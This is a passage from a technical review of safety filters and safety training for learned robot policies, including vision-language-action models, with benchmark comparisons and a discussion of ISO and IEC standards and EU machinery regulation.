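Each value of d now gives a different velocity, so the velocity's density follows from the density of d by a change of variables. Drawing a sample takes only one optimisation.

With a smaller τ the robot can move closer to the limit, but the unsafe draws bunch together again. At μ − d = −0.5, a small change in d changes the velocity by about 2% of that amount when τ is 0.001, and about 0.25% when τ is 0.0001. The gradient formula divides by this sensitivity, so it becomes numerically difficult as τ approaches zero.

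The method guarantees safety only if the constraints cover every disturbance the robot can meet. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that the probability of staying safe is below 1 when engineers estimate the disturbances from a finite set of measurements.

### Which intervention is best for learning?

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three interventions on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The interventions used the same set of safe states. The researchers trained five learning algorithms ten times in each configuration. These included TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and two versions of PPO.

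No robot with a filter violated the safety constraint. Without one, TD3 and the continuous version of PPO had violation rates of about 95% on the quadrotor, even after training. Averaged over the five learners, random replacement gave the highest reward on this task and intervened least. The results for individual learners are less clear. The table shows average rewards on the quadrotor without a penalty for interventions, and values closer to zero are better.

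| Learner | Projection | Random replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.16 |

Each intervention was the best for one of these learners, and many of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations, which range from 0.03 to 0.16. The overall average alone is therefore not enough reason to choose replacement. Krasowski and colleagues also recommend replacement because it is easy to implement. They had more trouble with projection, because small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

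The data the learner recorded sometimes mattered more than the choice of intervention. For PPO with discrete actions and projection, adding a penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and reduced the share of altered commands from 46% to 2%. With random replacement, recording the executed command instead of the proposed one lowered the same learner's reward from −0.13 to −0.42.

Masking may have been at a disadvantage in this benchmark. Its allowed set had to be a box with the same centre as the full range of commands, which can exclude many safe commands. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this restriction and tested three masks that work with more general convex sets:

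- The *ray mask* pulls each command towards the centre of the allowed set, in proportion to how far the set extends in that direction.
- The *generator mask* describes the set as a sum of line segments and lets the policy choose a position along each.
- The *distributional mask* truncates the policy's distribution and samples from the remainder with a random walk.

The ray mask leaves the policy-gradient formula unchanged because its mapping doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Truncation adds a term for the total probability of the safe commands. Stolz and colleagues ignore this term because it is too hard to compute. It depends only on the state, so it would cancel on average if learning used the exact difference between each action's value and the policy's average. But PPO estimates this difference and makes several updates with the same data, so ignoring the term can bias learning.

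All the policies trained with PPO, ten times per configuration. The table gives their average scores after training, and higher is better.

| Task | Share of commands allowed | No filter | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
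| Quadrotor in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Two-legged walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Masking and replacement performed about equally well on the quadrotors, but masking was clearly better on the other two tasks. The walker's constraint was a limit on total power, and exceeding it ended the run, which explains the very low score without a filter. Based on the three tasks other than the walker, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the allowed set isn't too small. The walker doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the smallest allowed set, yet masking had one of its clearest advantages there.

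On the walker, computing time increased by a factor of 2.5 with replacement, 2.7 with the ray mask and 1.6 with the generator mask. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than unfiltered PPO, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of the walker test.

These masks still require a convex set, which can't have a gap in the middle. When a person stands directly ahead of the corridor robot, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, one on each side. A convex mask can include only one of them, so the mask would determine whether the robot goes left or right before the policy selects an angle.

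### Switching the filter on only where it is needed

A filter that checks every command can use far more computing time than the policy itself. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by verifying the policy before deployment and running the filter, called a shield, only where verification found a possible problem.

They trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated navigation tasks and selected the best five for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each one was unsafe. These results don't conflict, because by the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 3%. In a separate measurement without a shield, the same policies had collision rates between 0.2% and 0.6%.

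A shield that was always on prevented these collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but computing an episode took 31 to 40 times as long. The method of Corsi and colleagues avoids many of the unnecessary checks in four steps:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and labels each as probably safe or unsafe.
2. A verifier checks the probably safe regions and relabels any that contain an unsafe input.
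3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were around 60,000 on average, into a much smaller number of larger ones.
4. During operation, the robot runs the shield only if its current input lies in one of these larger regions.

Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions. This causes unnecessary checks but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

| Task | Time with the shield on | Slowdown, always on | Slowdown, guided |
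|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The guided shield reduced total computing time by 41% to 65% on Particle World and by 21% to 71% on Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way using only local sensors. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on Particle World. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step on Mapless Navigation, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic.

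These savings require tying the shield to one policy, so the engineer has to repeat the analysis after every retraining. The method also works poorly for policies that sample their actions. Even where the network's preferred action is safe, other actions may be unsafe, and a softmax policy gives all of them some probability.

### When the filter stops the robot or has no answer

A filter can block safe commands because its calculation has to cover the worst case. The predictive filter described above slows the robot whenever someone is within 2.8 metres, although people in hospitals rarely run suddenly towards a robot. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative filter leaves only trivial behaviour, such as a car staying parked at the roadside forever.

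Sensing errors require a further margin. If the distance sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high, a robot that should stop 0.5 metres from an obstacle will stop at 0.4. The engineer can subtract the largest possible error from every reading, but then, at a reading of 0.8 metres, the permitted approach speed falls from 0.3 to 0.2 metres per second. As with the proofs for fixed policies, no margin protects a person whom the camera misses, so Krasowski and colleagues want the perception system verified too.

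Barrier conditions can also conflict. Suppose a person 0.8 metres ahead of the robot walks towards it at 0.5 metres per second. With α = 1 and a limit of 0.5 metres, the robot has to back away at 0.2 metres per second or more. If another person is standing 0.6 metres behind it, a second condition limits its reverse speed to 0.1 metres per second. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though each condition can be met on its own. The engineer could let the solver relax one condition, but it would then no longer be a hard constraint. Planning the fallback for all the constraints together, as a predictive filter does, is safer. Here the robot might stop, which would satisfy passive safety but not the 0.5-metre limit.

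Even when the filter can always find a safe command, the robot may get stuck. Suppose the robot can move sideways, its policy always proposes 0.5 metres per second straight along the corridor, and a round obstacle lies directly ahead. At the distance limit, projection removes the forward motion and leaves a command of zero. The robot's state no longer changes, so a deterministic policy without memory keeps proposing the same command, and the robot stays safe but never reaches the ward.

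A little randomness can free the robot. If noise moves it one degree off-centre around the obstacle, projection leaves a small sideways velocity, which grows as the robot slides round. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the obstacle's centre, it would be level with the obstacle in about five seconds. A planner that picks a side would get it there sooner, and its rule for picking could be deterministic.

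## Can a large generative policy run safely behind a verified filter?

Filtering is currently the only one of the three routes that can offer a hard constraint for a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, because a filter's proof doesn't involve the policy's network. Keeping the robot useful is the harder problem, since the filter can push it into situations not covered by the policy's training data.

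### From noise to a chunk of actions

Most diffusion and flow-matching policies output a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. For an arm with seven joints, a chunk of 16 actions is a list of 112 numbers, ignoring the gripper. Flow matching starts with 112 random numbers, A, and changes them in N small steps:

A ← A − (1/N) · v(A, o, τ)

Here v is the output of a neural network, o is the robot's latest observation, and τ counts down from 1 to 0. After about ten steps, the numbers form a chunk, which is a sequence of actions like those in the demonstrations. A diffusion policy also starts from noise, but its network predicts the noise to remove at each step. The robot executes the first few actions of the chunk, takes a new observation and generates another chunk.

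Demonstrations are usually recorded without a filter, so a filter can push the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. For example, if every demonstrator passed a person in the corridor with half a metre to spare and the filter pushes the robot up against the wall, the camera shows a view that appears in no demonstration. The network still outputs a chunk of actions, but its training gives no reason to expect them to be sensible, and they may take the robot even further from familiar situations.

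The filter in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steered a robot arm's gripper around obstacles, but it sometimes raised the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task.

### Braking along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this problem by changing only the robot's speed. Their filter, PACS, can slow or stop the robot but never moves it off the path that the policy chose. It works in four steps:

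1. The policy generates a chunk. Starting from the current joint angles, PACS adds up the joint movements in the first few actions to get a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest trajectory through all the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 milliseconds.
3. A thousand times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of the trajectory and adds a braking motion along the same path. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking error. It also computes all the space a person could reach, allowing for measurement error, sensor delay and limits on human speed and acceleration.
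4. If the two regions don't overlap, or if the task permits contact and any contact would be gentle enough, the robot executes the piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

The robot always has a verified braking motion available, by the same induction as for other predictive filters. Each check takes 0.2 milliseconds on average. The six actions executed from each chunk last 0.2 seconds on the real robot, which leaves time for about 200 checks.

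Earlier filters that braked along the path accepted only one goal position at a time and required the robot to stop there. To follow a chunk of actions, the robot would have to stop at every waypoint or skip some. PACS plans through the whole chunk, so the robot can keep moving.

Slowing the robot must not itself put the policy in an unfamiliar situation. The policies on the real robot therefore receive camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so an arm stopped halfway through a motion gives the same joint readings as one passing through the same position at full speed.

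### Does braking preserve task success?

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks, called Lift, Can and Square, while a ball moved around the table in preset patterns. The results table shows success rates over 100 runs per task. The ranges cover results under two safety rules, one that permits gentle contact and one that requires the robot to stop wherever contact is possible.

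| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS planner with braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, one action at a time | 0.94–0.97 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.41–0.44 |
| PACS | 0.93–0.97 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.69–0.72 |

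Römer and colleagues conclude that success stays within 5 percentage points of the unsafe policy, which is true if the comparison is with the second row. Compared with the original controller, however, average success falls by about 20 points, and success on Square roughly halves.

Adding PACS to this policy would lower its score by about 20 points. The drop is already there with braking switched off, so braking can't be the cause. The original controller follows gripper positions directly, while PACS has to convert them to joint angles, and Römer and colleagues suspect that small conversion errors explain the drop on Square. The original controller also executed eight actions before replanning, while PACS executed only two, which may have contributed.

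The real robot's policies output joint movements, so they don't need the conversion. The robot, a Franka arm, had to sort blocks while a person took some of them away, take blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. In the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. A diffusion policy controlled the arm in all three tasks. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that uses flow matching, controlled it only in the handover. Each row covers 30 runs per setting.

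| Task | Policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS on, the robot never violated its constraints, and average success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. With 120 runs per setting, a true loss of up to about nine percentage points could have gone unnoticed. A separate sorting test with nobody nearby compared the PACS planner with sending the policy's actions straight to the robot. Both succeeded in 93% of runs, and the planner cut the average time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds. The claim that PACS preserves success therefore has reasonable support for policies that output joint movements, but much less for policies that output gripper positions.

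A violation here means that the robot was moving too fast in a place where a person could have reached it, even if nobody did. Römer and colleagues give the unfiltered policies a safe success rate of zero because every unfiltered run contained at least one violation, though not necessarily a collision.

PACS also has a weakness with fixed obstacles. If a box stands on the intended path, the robot brakes in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for hazards that move away and leave fixed obstacles to future work.

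### Do barrier filters always ruin the task?

The barrier filter in the simulated tests used the same joint conversion as PACS, so its 4% success rate should be compared with 70%, not 91%. In the real sorting task, the filter succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. The recorded paths show the filter pushing the arm away from the person into areas the demonstrations didn't cover, where the policy often couldn't recover.

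Other barrier filters have done far better. Hu and colleagues built AEGIS for π0.5, a vision-language-action model that uses flow matching. Before the robot starts, a separate vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds this object in the camera image, depth cameras measure its surface, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around the measured points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. At each step, the barrier program takes about 0.36 milliseconds to make the smallest change to the policy's commands that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

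To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects to 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, either beside the target or in the robot's path. Over 1,600 episodes, AEGIS reduced the collision rate from 83% to 31% and raised task success from 58% to 68%. Success can rise because an unfiltered robot often knocks over an object that then blocks its target. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54% to 46%.

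In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) reran AEGIS and another barrier filter, OSCBF, on the same model. With static obstacles, success was 60% without a filter, 65% with AEGIS and 61% with OSCBF. When most of the obstacles moved, it was 63% without a filter, 63% with AEGIS and 65% with OSCBF.

A success rate of 4% is therefore not typical of barrier filters. The hazards may account for much of the difference. Those in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests moved at only 5 centimetres per second. AEGIS protects only the gripper against a single object, so it rarely has to push the robot far. In the sorting task, a person kept reaching into the area where the robot had to work. Neither Römer and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested the other team's filter, so these results don't show how AEGIS would perform next to a person who keeps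 reaching into its workspace. PACS would probably do badly on SafeLIBERO, because many of the obstacles there are stationary and in the robot's path.

The corridor robot could use both kinds of intervention. It could brake while a person walks past, but it would need a new path to get around a parked trolley.

### Protecting the rest of the arm

AEGIS can't stop a robot's forearm from sweeping a glass off the table while its gripper stays clear. Agarwal and Raghunathan extend it with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and add one barrier condition for each. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. In static scenes, guarding the extra parts reduced collisions from 31% to 25%, with no statistically significant change in success.

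The filter also tracks the hazard by following a set of points on the object from one camera image to the next and moving the ellipsoid with them. It does this every fifth step, taking about 3 milliseconds each time. When obstacles moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the robot collided in 22% of episodes with tracking and 30% with the ellipsoid left at its starting position. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered runs and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. It completed 11 of its tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

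*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. Its filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones, rather than describing each obstacle by a shape. It then solves Poisson's equation for a function h that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the corridor is 2 metres wide and y is the distance from one wall. If the second derivative of h has to be −2 everywhere and h has to be zero at both walls, the solution is

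h(y) = y(2 − y)

The function h is 1 in the middle of the corridor and falls to zero at either wall, so it can serve as a control barrier function. In three dimensions, a computer finds h on a grid for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points, so that no obstacle can slip between them. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points on that object.

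A grid fine enough for cluttered scenes needs a lot of computation. With 1-centimetre cells throughout a workspace 2.4 metres across, each update took 262 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues used 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells only around the task, which cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA lowered the collision rate from 77% to 9%, compared with 27% for AEGIS. Without the extra points on held objects, VLPSA's rate would have been 23%. Overall success was 49% without a filter, 56% with VLPSA and 68% with AEGIS. On the tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA lowered success from 50% to 39%, often because the policy kept trying to pick up something that the filter wouldn't let it touch. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was 52% with VLPSA and 54% with AEGIS, so most of the additional collisions that VLPSA prevents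 become failures without a collision.

### Finding the target instead of the hazard

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a filter, KNOWS, that gets its information about obstacles partly from the policy itself. π0.5's attention heads are parts of the network that give different weights to different areas of the image, and one of them consistently gives most weight to the object the robot is about to handle. KNOWS tracks every movable object in the scene, uses this head to find the target, and treats the other objects as obstacles. If no object gets clearly more weight than the rest, it treats them all as obstacles, including the target.

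Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond, but detecting and tracking the objects takes much longer. The whole filter averages 49.3 milliseconds per step on a workstation, and the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds, so a step more than 0.7 milliseconds slower than average would be late.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. In static scenes, KNOWS collided in 27% of episodes on average and the other filter in 21%, though the researchers call the two comparable. With moving obstacles, KNOWS collided in 27% and the other filter in 71%.

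The next table compares each model's results with and without its filter. The teams used different starting positions and definitions of a collision, so the fairest comparison is within a row.

| Filter | Obstacles | Parts protected | Collisions without and with the filter | Success without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Static | Gripper | 83%, 31% | 58%, 68% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | Mostly moving | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 66%, 27% | 63%, 61% |
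| VLPSA | Static | Whole arm and held object | 77%, 9% | 49%, 56% |
| KNOWS | Moving | Gripper | 76%, 27% | 69%, 69% |

### Why do verified filters still collide?

Collision rates of 9% and 27% are compatible with the guarantees because each guarantee covers only a model of the robot and its surroundings. The simulated robot regularly operates outside that model's assumptions.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. This guarantee therefore depends on the vision-language model naming the right object and the cameras measuring all of it. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre, which can also cut off part of a long object. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

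Better perception would reduce collisions but probably wouldn't eliminate them. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave their filter the exact shape and motion of each hazard, the robot still collided in 18% of episodes with obstacles that moved 30 centimetres, compared with 22% when the filter relied on cameras. In static scenes, exact information reduced the rate from 25% to 14%. The proof assumes continuous control, but the simulated robot holds each command for 50 milliseconds. The joints may also move differently from what the filter predicts. If the barrier conditions have no solution, the filter executes the policy's original command, so the robot has no protection when it may need it most. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

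The definition of a collision also inflates the figures. Agarwal and Raghunathan count any episode in which the hazard moves by more than 1 millimetre, even if the robot pushed another object into it. If only direct contact between the robot and the hazard is counted, the average rate with the filter falls from 27% to 13%.

VLPSA's proof covers the entire arm and the held object, provided the map marks every obstacle as occupied and the motors follow the commanded speeds. The cameras can't map an object they never see, and a held object can slip. An obstacle can also approach too fast for the arm to avoid within its speed limits. In simulation, the filter had noiseless perception. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real arm among people and moving objects but don't report success rates for those runs.

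The most modest claim comes from Park and colleagues, who simplified the barrier condition for KNOWS and describe the result as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. If the conditions have no solution, the robot stops.

The filters also fail in different ways when they misidentify an object. AEGIS and the filter by Agarwal and Raghunathan protect only the object that the vision-language model names. In 6 of 624 episodes testing the latter, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object. KNOWS and VLPSA avoid everything they detect except the objects the robot is supposed to handle. This seems the safer default because they still avoid objects they can't identify. It becomes dangerous if they mistake a hazard for the target and stop avoiding it.

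PACS assumes that a separate system measures where people are, with a known maximum error, so it doesn't have to identify objects from camera images. Its proof also covers moving people and a verified way to stop, which none of the barrier filters in the table offers. If the measuring system misses a person, however, PACS's proof is no more useful than those for the barrier filters.

### Correcting the chunk while the network generates it

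A filter can also correct the unfinished chunk between denoising steps. The network then continues from the corrected numbers and can adapt the rest of the chunk to the correction.

Römer and colleagues review several versions of this idea. The simplest adds the gradient of a safety cost at each denoising step, which steers the chunk towards safe motion but does not guarantee it. Others project the unfinished chunk onto a safe set or, like SafeDiffuser, apply barrier conditions. These offer some guarantees, but Römer and colleagues consider them too slow for anything except simple systems and planning in advance.

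English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, show that the computation can be modest if the filter considers only the gripper's position. π0.5 generates ten actions in ten denoising steps. After each step, the filter predicts where the gripper would be after each action and computes its distance B_j from the obstacle's safety margin. It requires

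B_j ≥ (1 − γ) · B_{j−1}

for every action j, with γ = 0.9, so no single action may use up more than 90% of the remaining distance. If the chunk breaks this condition, the filter looks for the smallest correction that restores it. Each correction takes less than a millisecond.

Suppose the gripper starts 28 centimetres from the margin and each action in the chunk moves it 3 centimetres straight towards the obstacle. After nine actions it is 1 centimetre from the margin, and the tenth would take it over. A filter that checks one action at a time leaves the first nine unchanged and cuts the tenth from 3 centimetres to 0.9. A filter that corrects the whole chunk makes a much gentler change, shortening each of the ten actions by about a quarter of a centimetre.

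On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 83% of episodes and completed the task in 82%. English and colleagues compare these results with 78% and 68% for a version of AEGIS that controls only the gripper's position. The biggest difference was on the longest tasks, where the success rates were 77% and 44%, respectively.

The comparison favours the new method, which received obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to estimate them from camera images. The new method also seems to have had more time, which may explain part of its higher success rate. AEGIS was limited to 300 steps on most tasks, but the new method averaged 484 steps on one of them.

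The method's guarantee is also limited. The filter makes its last correction after the final denoising step, so the finished chunk should meet the barrier conditions if the solver finds a solution. But the conditions cover only the gripper's predicted positions, and the prediction assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Even with perfect knowledge of where the obstacles were, the robot collided in 17% of episodes. An engineer who needs a hard constraint would still need a verified filter after the generator, though correcting the chunk first might leave that filter less to correct.

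### Training the policy to avoid collisions

Safety training changes the network itself, so the robot needs no filter and no separate obstacle detection when it runs. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, apply this to a diffusion policy that has already learned its tasks. They assign a cost c(s, a) to unsafe behaviour, such as collisions or excessive force, and train the policy μ towards a new policy

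π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(−λ · c(s, a))

A larger λ makes the new policy take costly actions less often. Suppose the corridor robot passes on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and someone is now walking close to the left wall, so going left has a cost of 1. With λ = 2, the probability of going left falls to 0.24. With λ = 10, it is about one in 9,400. As with a softmax policy, the exponential is never zero, so no value of λ satisfies a hard constraint.

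Training uses the policy's own runs and requires no new demonstrations or task rewards. Wu and colleagues increase λ gradually, because a sudden change can take the robot into states it can't handle, and without a task reward nothing would teach it to recover. They prove that the expected cost doesn't rise from one stage to the next if training finds the best solution at each stage. Across simulated and real manipulation tasks, they report an average of 31.0% fewer safety violations and a 30.7% improvement in task success. The cost function may need exact object positions during training, but the finished policy doesn't.

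SafeVLA (Borong Zhang et al., 2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model. It limits expected cost, as other constrained Markov decision processes do. With this approach, the robot usually has to collide with things to learn. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this trial and error into a learned model that predicts future video frames. A second network estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the average cost over a group of runs should stay below 0.2.

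This budget allows a run with three certain contacts and no other risk, since its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. The limit applies to the contacts a network predicts, which may differ from those that happen.

The *SafeDojo* experiments started every method from the same model, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target, as in training, *SafeDojo* completed 8.25 percentage points more episodes without a collision than the best of the other methods, which included SafeVLA and AEGIS. With obstacles elsewhere along the robot's path, *SafeDojo* was only competitive with the best method that learned without a video model. An engineer therefore can't assume that a policy trained to avoid obstacles in one place will avoid them as well elsewhere.

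Training and filtering can work together. A policy trained to stay away from hazards gives a filter less to correct, and the filter can enforce hard constraints, which training can't. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data from the unfamiliar states that a filter pushes the robot into, so that the policy learns how to continue from there.

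## Do safety standards and regulators require determinism?

The main safety texts for robots and aircraft don't require the policy that carries out the task to give one action per state, although engineers often claim that regulators certify only deterministic systems. The texts restrict what a machine may do and how often its protective functions may fail. A manufacturer can try to certify the policy itself, or it can certify a system around the policy that keeps people safe even when the policy makes mistakes. The texts generally suit the second approach better.

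### Failure rates for industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Manufacturers don't have to use it, but European authorities presume that a robot built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Commission listed ISO 10218:2025 under the current Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

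The standard sets reliability levels for safety functions, such as stopping the robot when someone enters its work area. The 2011 edition required nearly the same level for all of them. The new edition gives each function a default level, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. The default for an emergency stop is performance level (PL) c or safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The default is stricter, PL d or SIL 2, for a protective stop and for enforcing a reduced-speed limit of at most 250 millimetres per second.

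Each safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a range of failure rates. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control supplier KEBA, lists SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour as one way to meet the new requirements. At that limit, a robot would have one failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 260 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would have one about every three months. A dangerous failure means the protective function wouldn't work when needed, so it can injure someone only if a hazard occurs before anyone notices the fault.

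A figure like KEBA's doesn't rule out randomness. The corridor robot with Gaussian noise on its speed had about 4 × 10⁻⁵ unsafe draws an hour when its mean command was six standard deviations below the limit. At 6.7 standard deviations, the rate falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is below KEBA's figure.

But the calculation covers only the noise, and the levels mainly measure random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Functional-safety standards deal with design errors through written requirements, reviews and tests during development. A neural policy is hard to develop this way, even if it is deterministic, because nobody wrote its rules and a reviewer can't check them line by line.

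Testing can't easily replace that process. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 6.8 million hours without a failure, or 770 years for one robot.

The standard also covers robots that share a space with people. The robot can monitor its speed and its distance from them, or limit the force and pressure of any contact. These limits apply to the robot's motion, so stochastic and deterministic policies have to meet the same ones. The corridor robot would need a different standard, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public.

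### Machine learning inside and outside the safety function

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, describes how AI can fit into this field. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It covers three uses of AI, given here with examples from the corridor:

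- AI carries out part of a safety function, as when a neural network detects people and triggers the brakes.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when a simple braking filter checks a large generative policy.
- AI helps engineers design a safety function, for example by searching for a barrier function that they then verify.

The report therefore recognises both learned safety functions and unverified policies behind conventional safety functions. Neither category depends on whether the AI gives one action per state.

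A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, on guidance, keeps all three uses. BSI says the document will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, with specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, on examples, was at the committee-draft stage when voting closed on 11 April 2026.

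### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding and replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machinery sold in the EU, probably including the corridor robot.

Its rules for control systems don't mention one action per state. They do require that faults and logic errors never lead to a hazardous situation. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate autonomously must meet three further conditions:

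- The machine must not act outside "its defined task and movement space".
- It must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The limit on task and movement space is a hard constraint, much like a set of allowed actions. A stochastic policy can comply if a filter keeps every command within that space, and the robot can log its random draws along with its other records.

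The Regulation restricts learning after deployment more than it restricts randomness. A machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A frozen stochastic policy may therefore comply more easily than a deterministic policy that keeps learning after deployment.

Machine learning in safety functions also triggers a stricter approval procedure. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two cover safety components and embedded systems that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. For embedded systems, the requirement applies only to the learned system, not the rest of the machine.

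A self-evolving person detector that triggers the corridor robot's brakes would need independent assessment. A generative policy behind a conventional filter probably wouldn't, because the filter performs the safety function. Conventional devices for detecting people are on a different list, and according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), they need independent assessment only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. So the law gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

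But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that never changes after training. Gowling WLG take the broad view that any machine learning in a safety function needs independent assessment. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations warned of inconsistent interpretations and asked to delay the assessment requirement until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, and the consolidated Regulation of 29 May 2026 doesn't include it. A manufacturer whose person detector is frozen after training would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

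### New dates for AI in machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which can include AI that protects people from machinery. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, the Act's main high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers can meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act, and that the Regulation's existing safety requirements remain in force.

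Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring independent assessment and records of safety-related decisions, but only if the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving. The records are for national authorities to check conformity, so this rule would not give the driver a right to see them.

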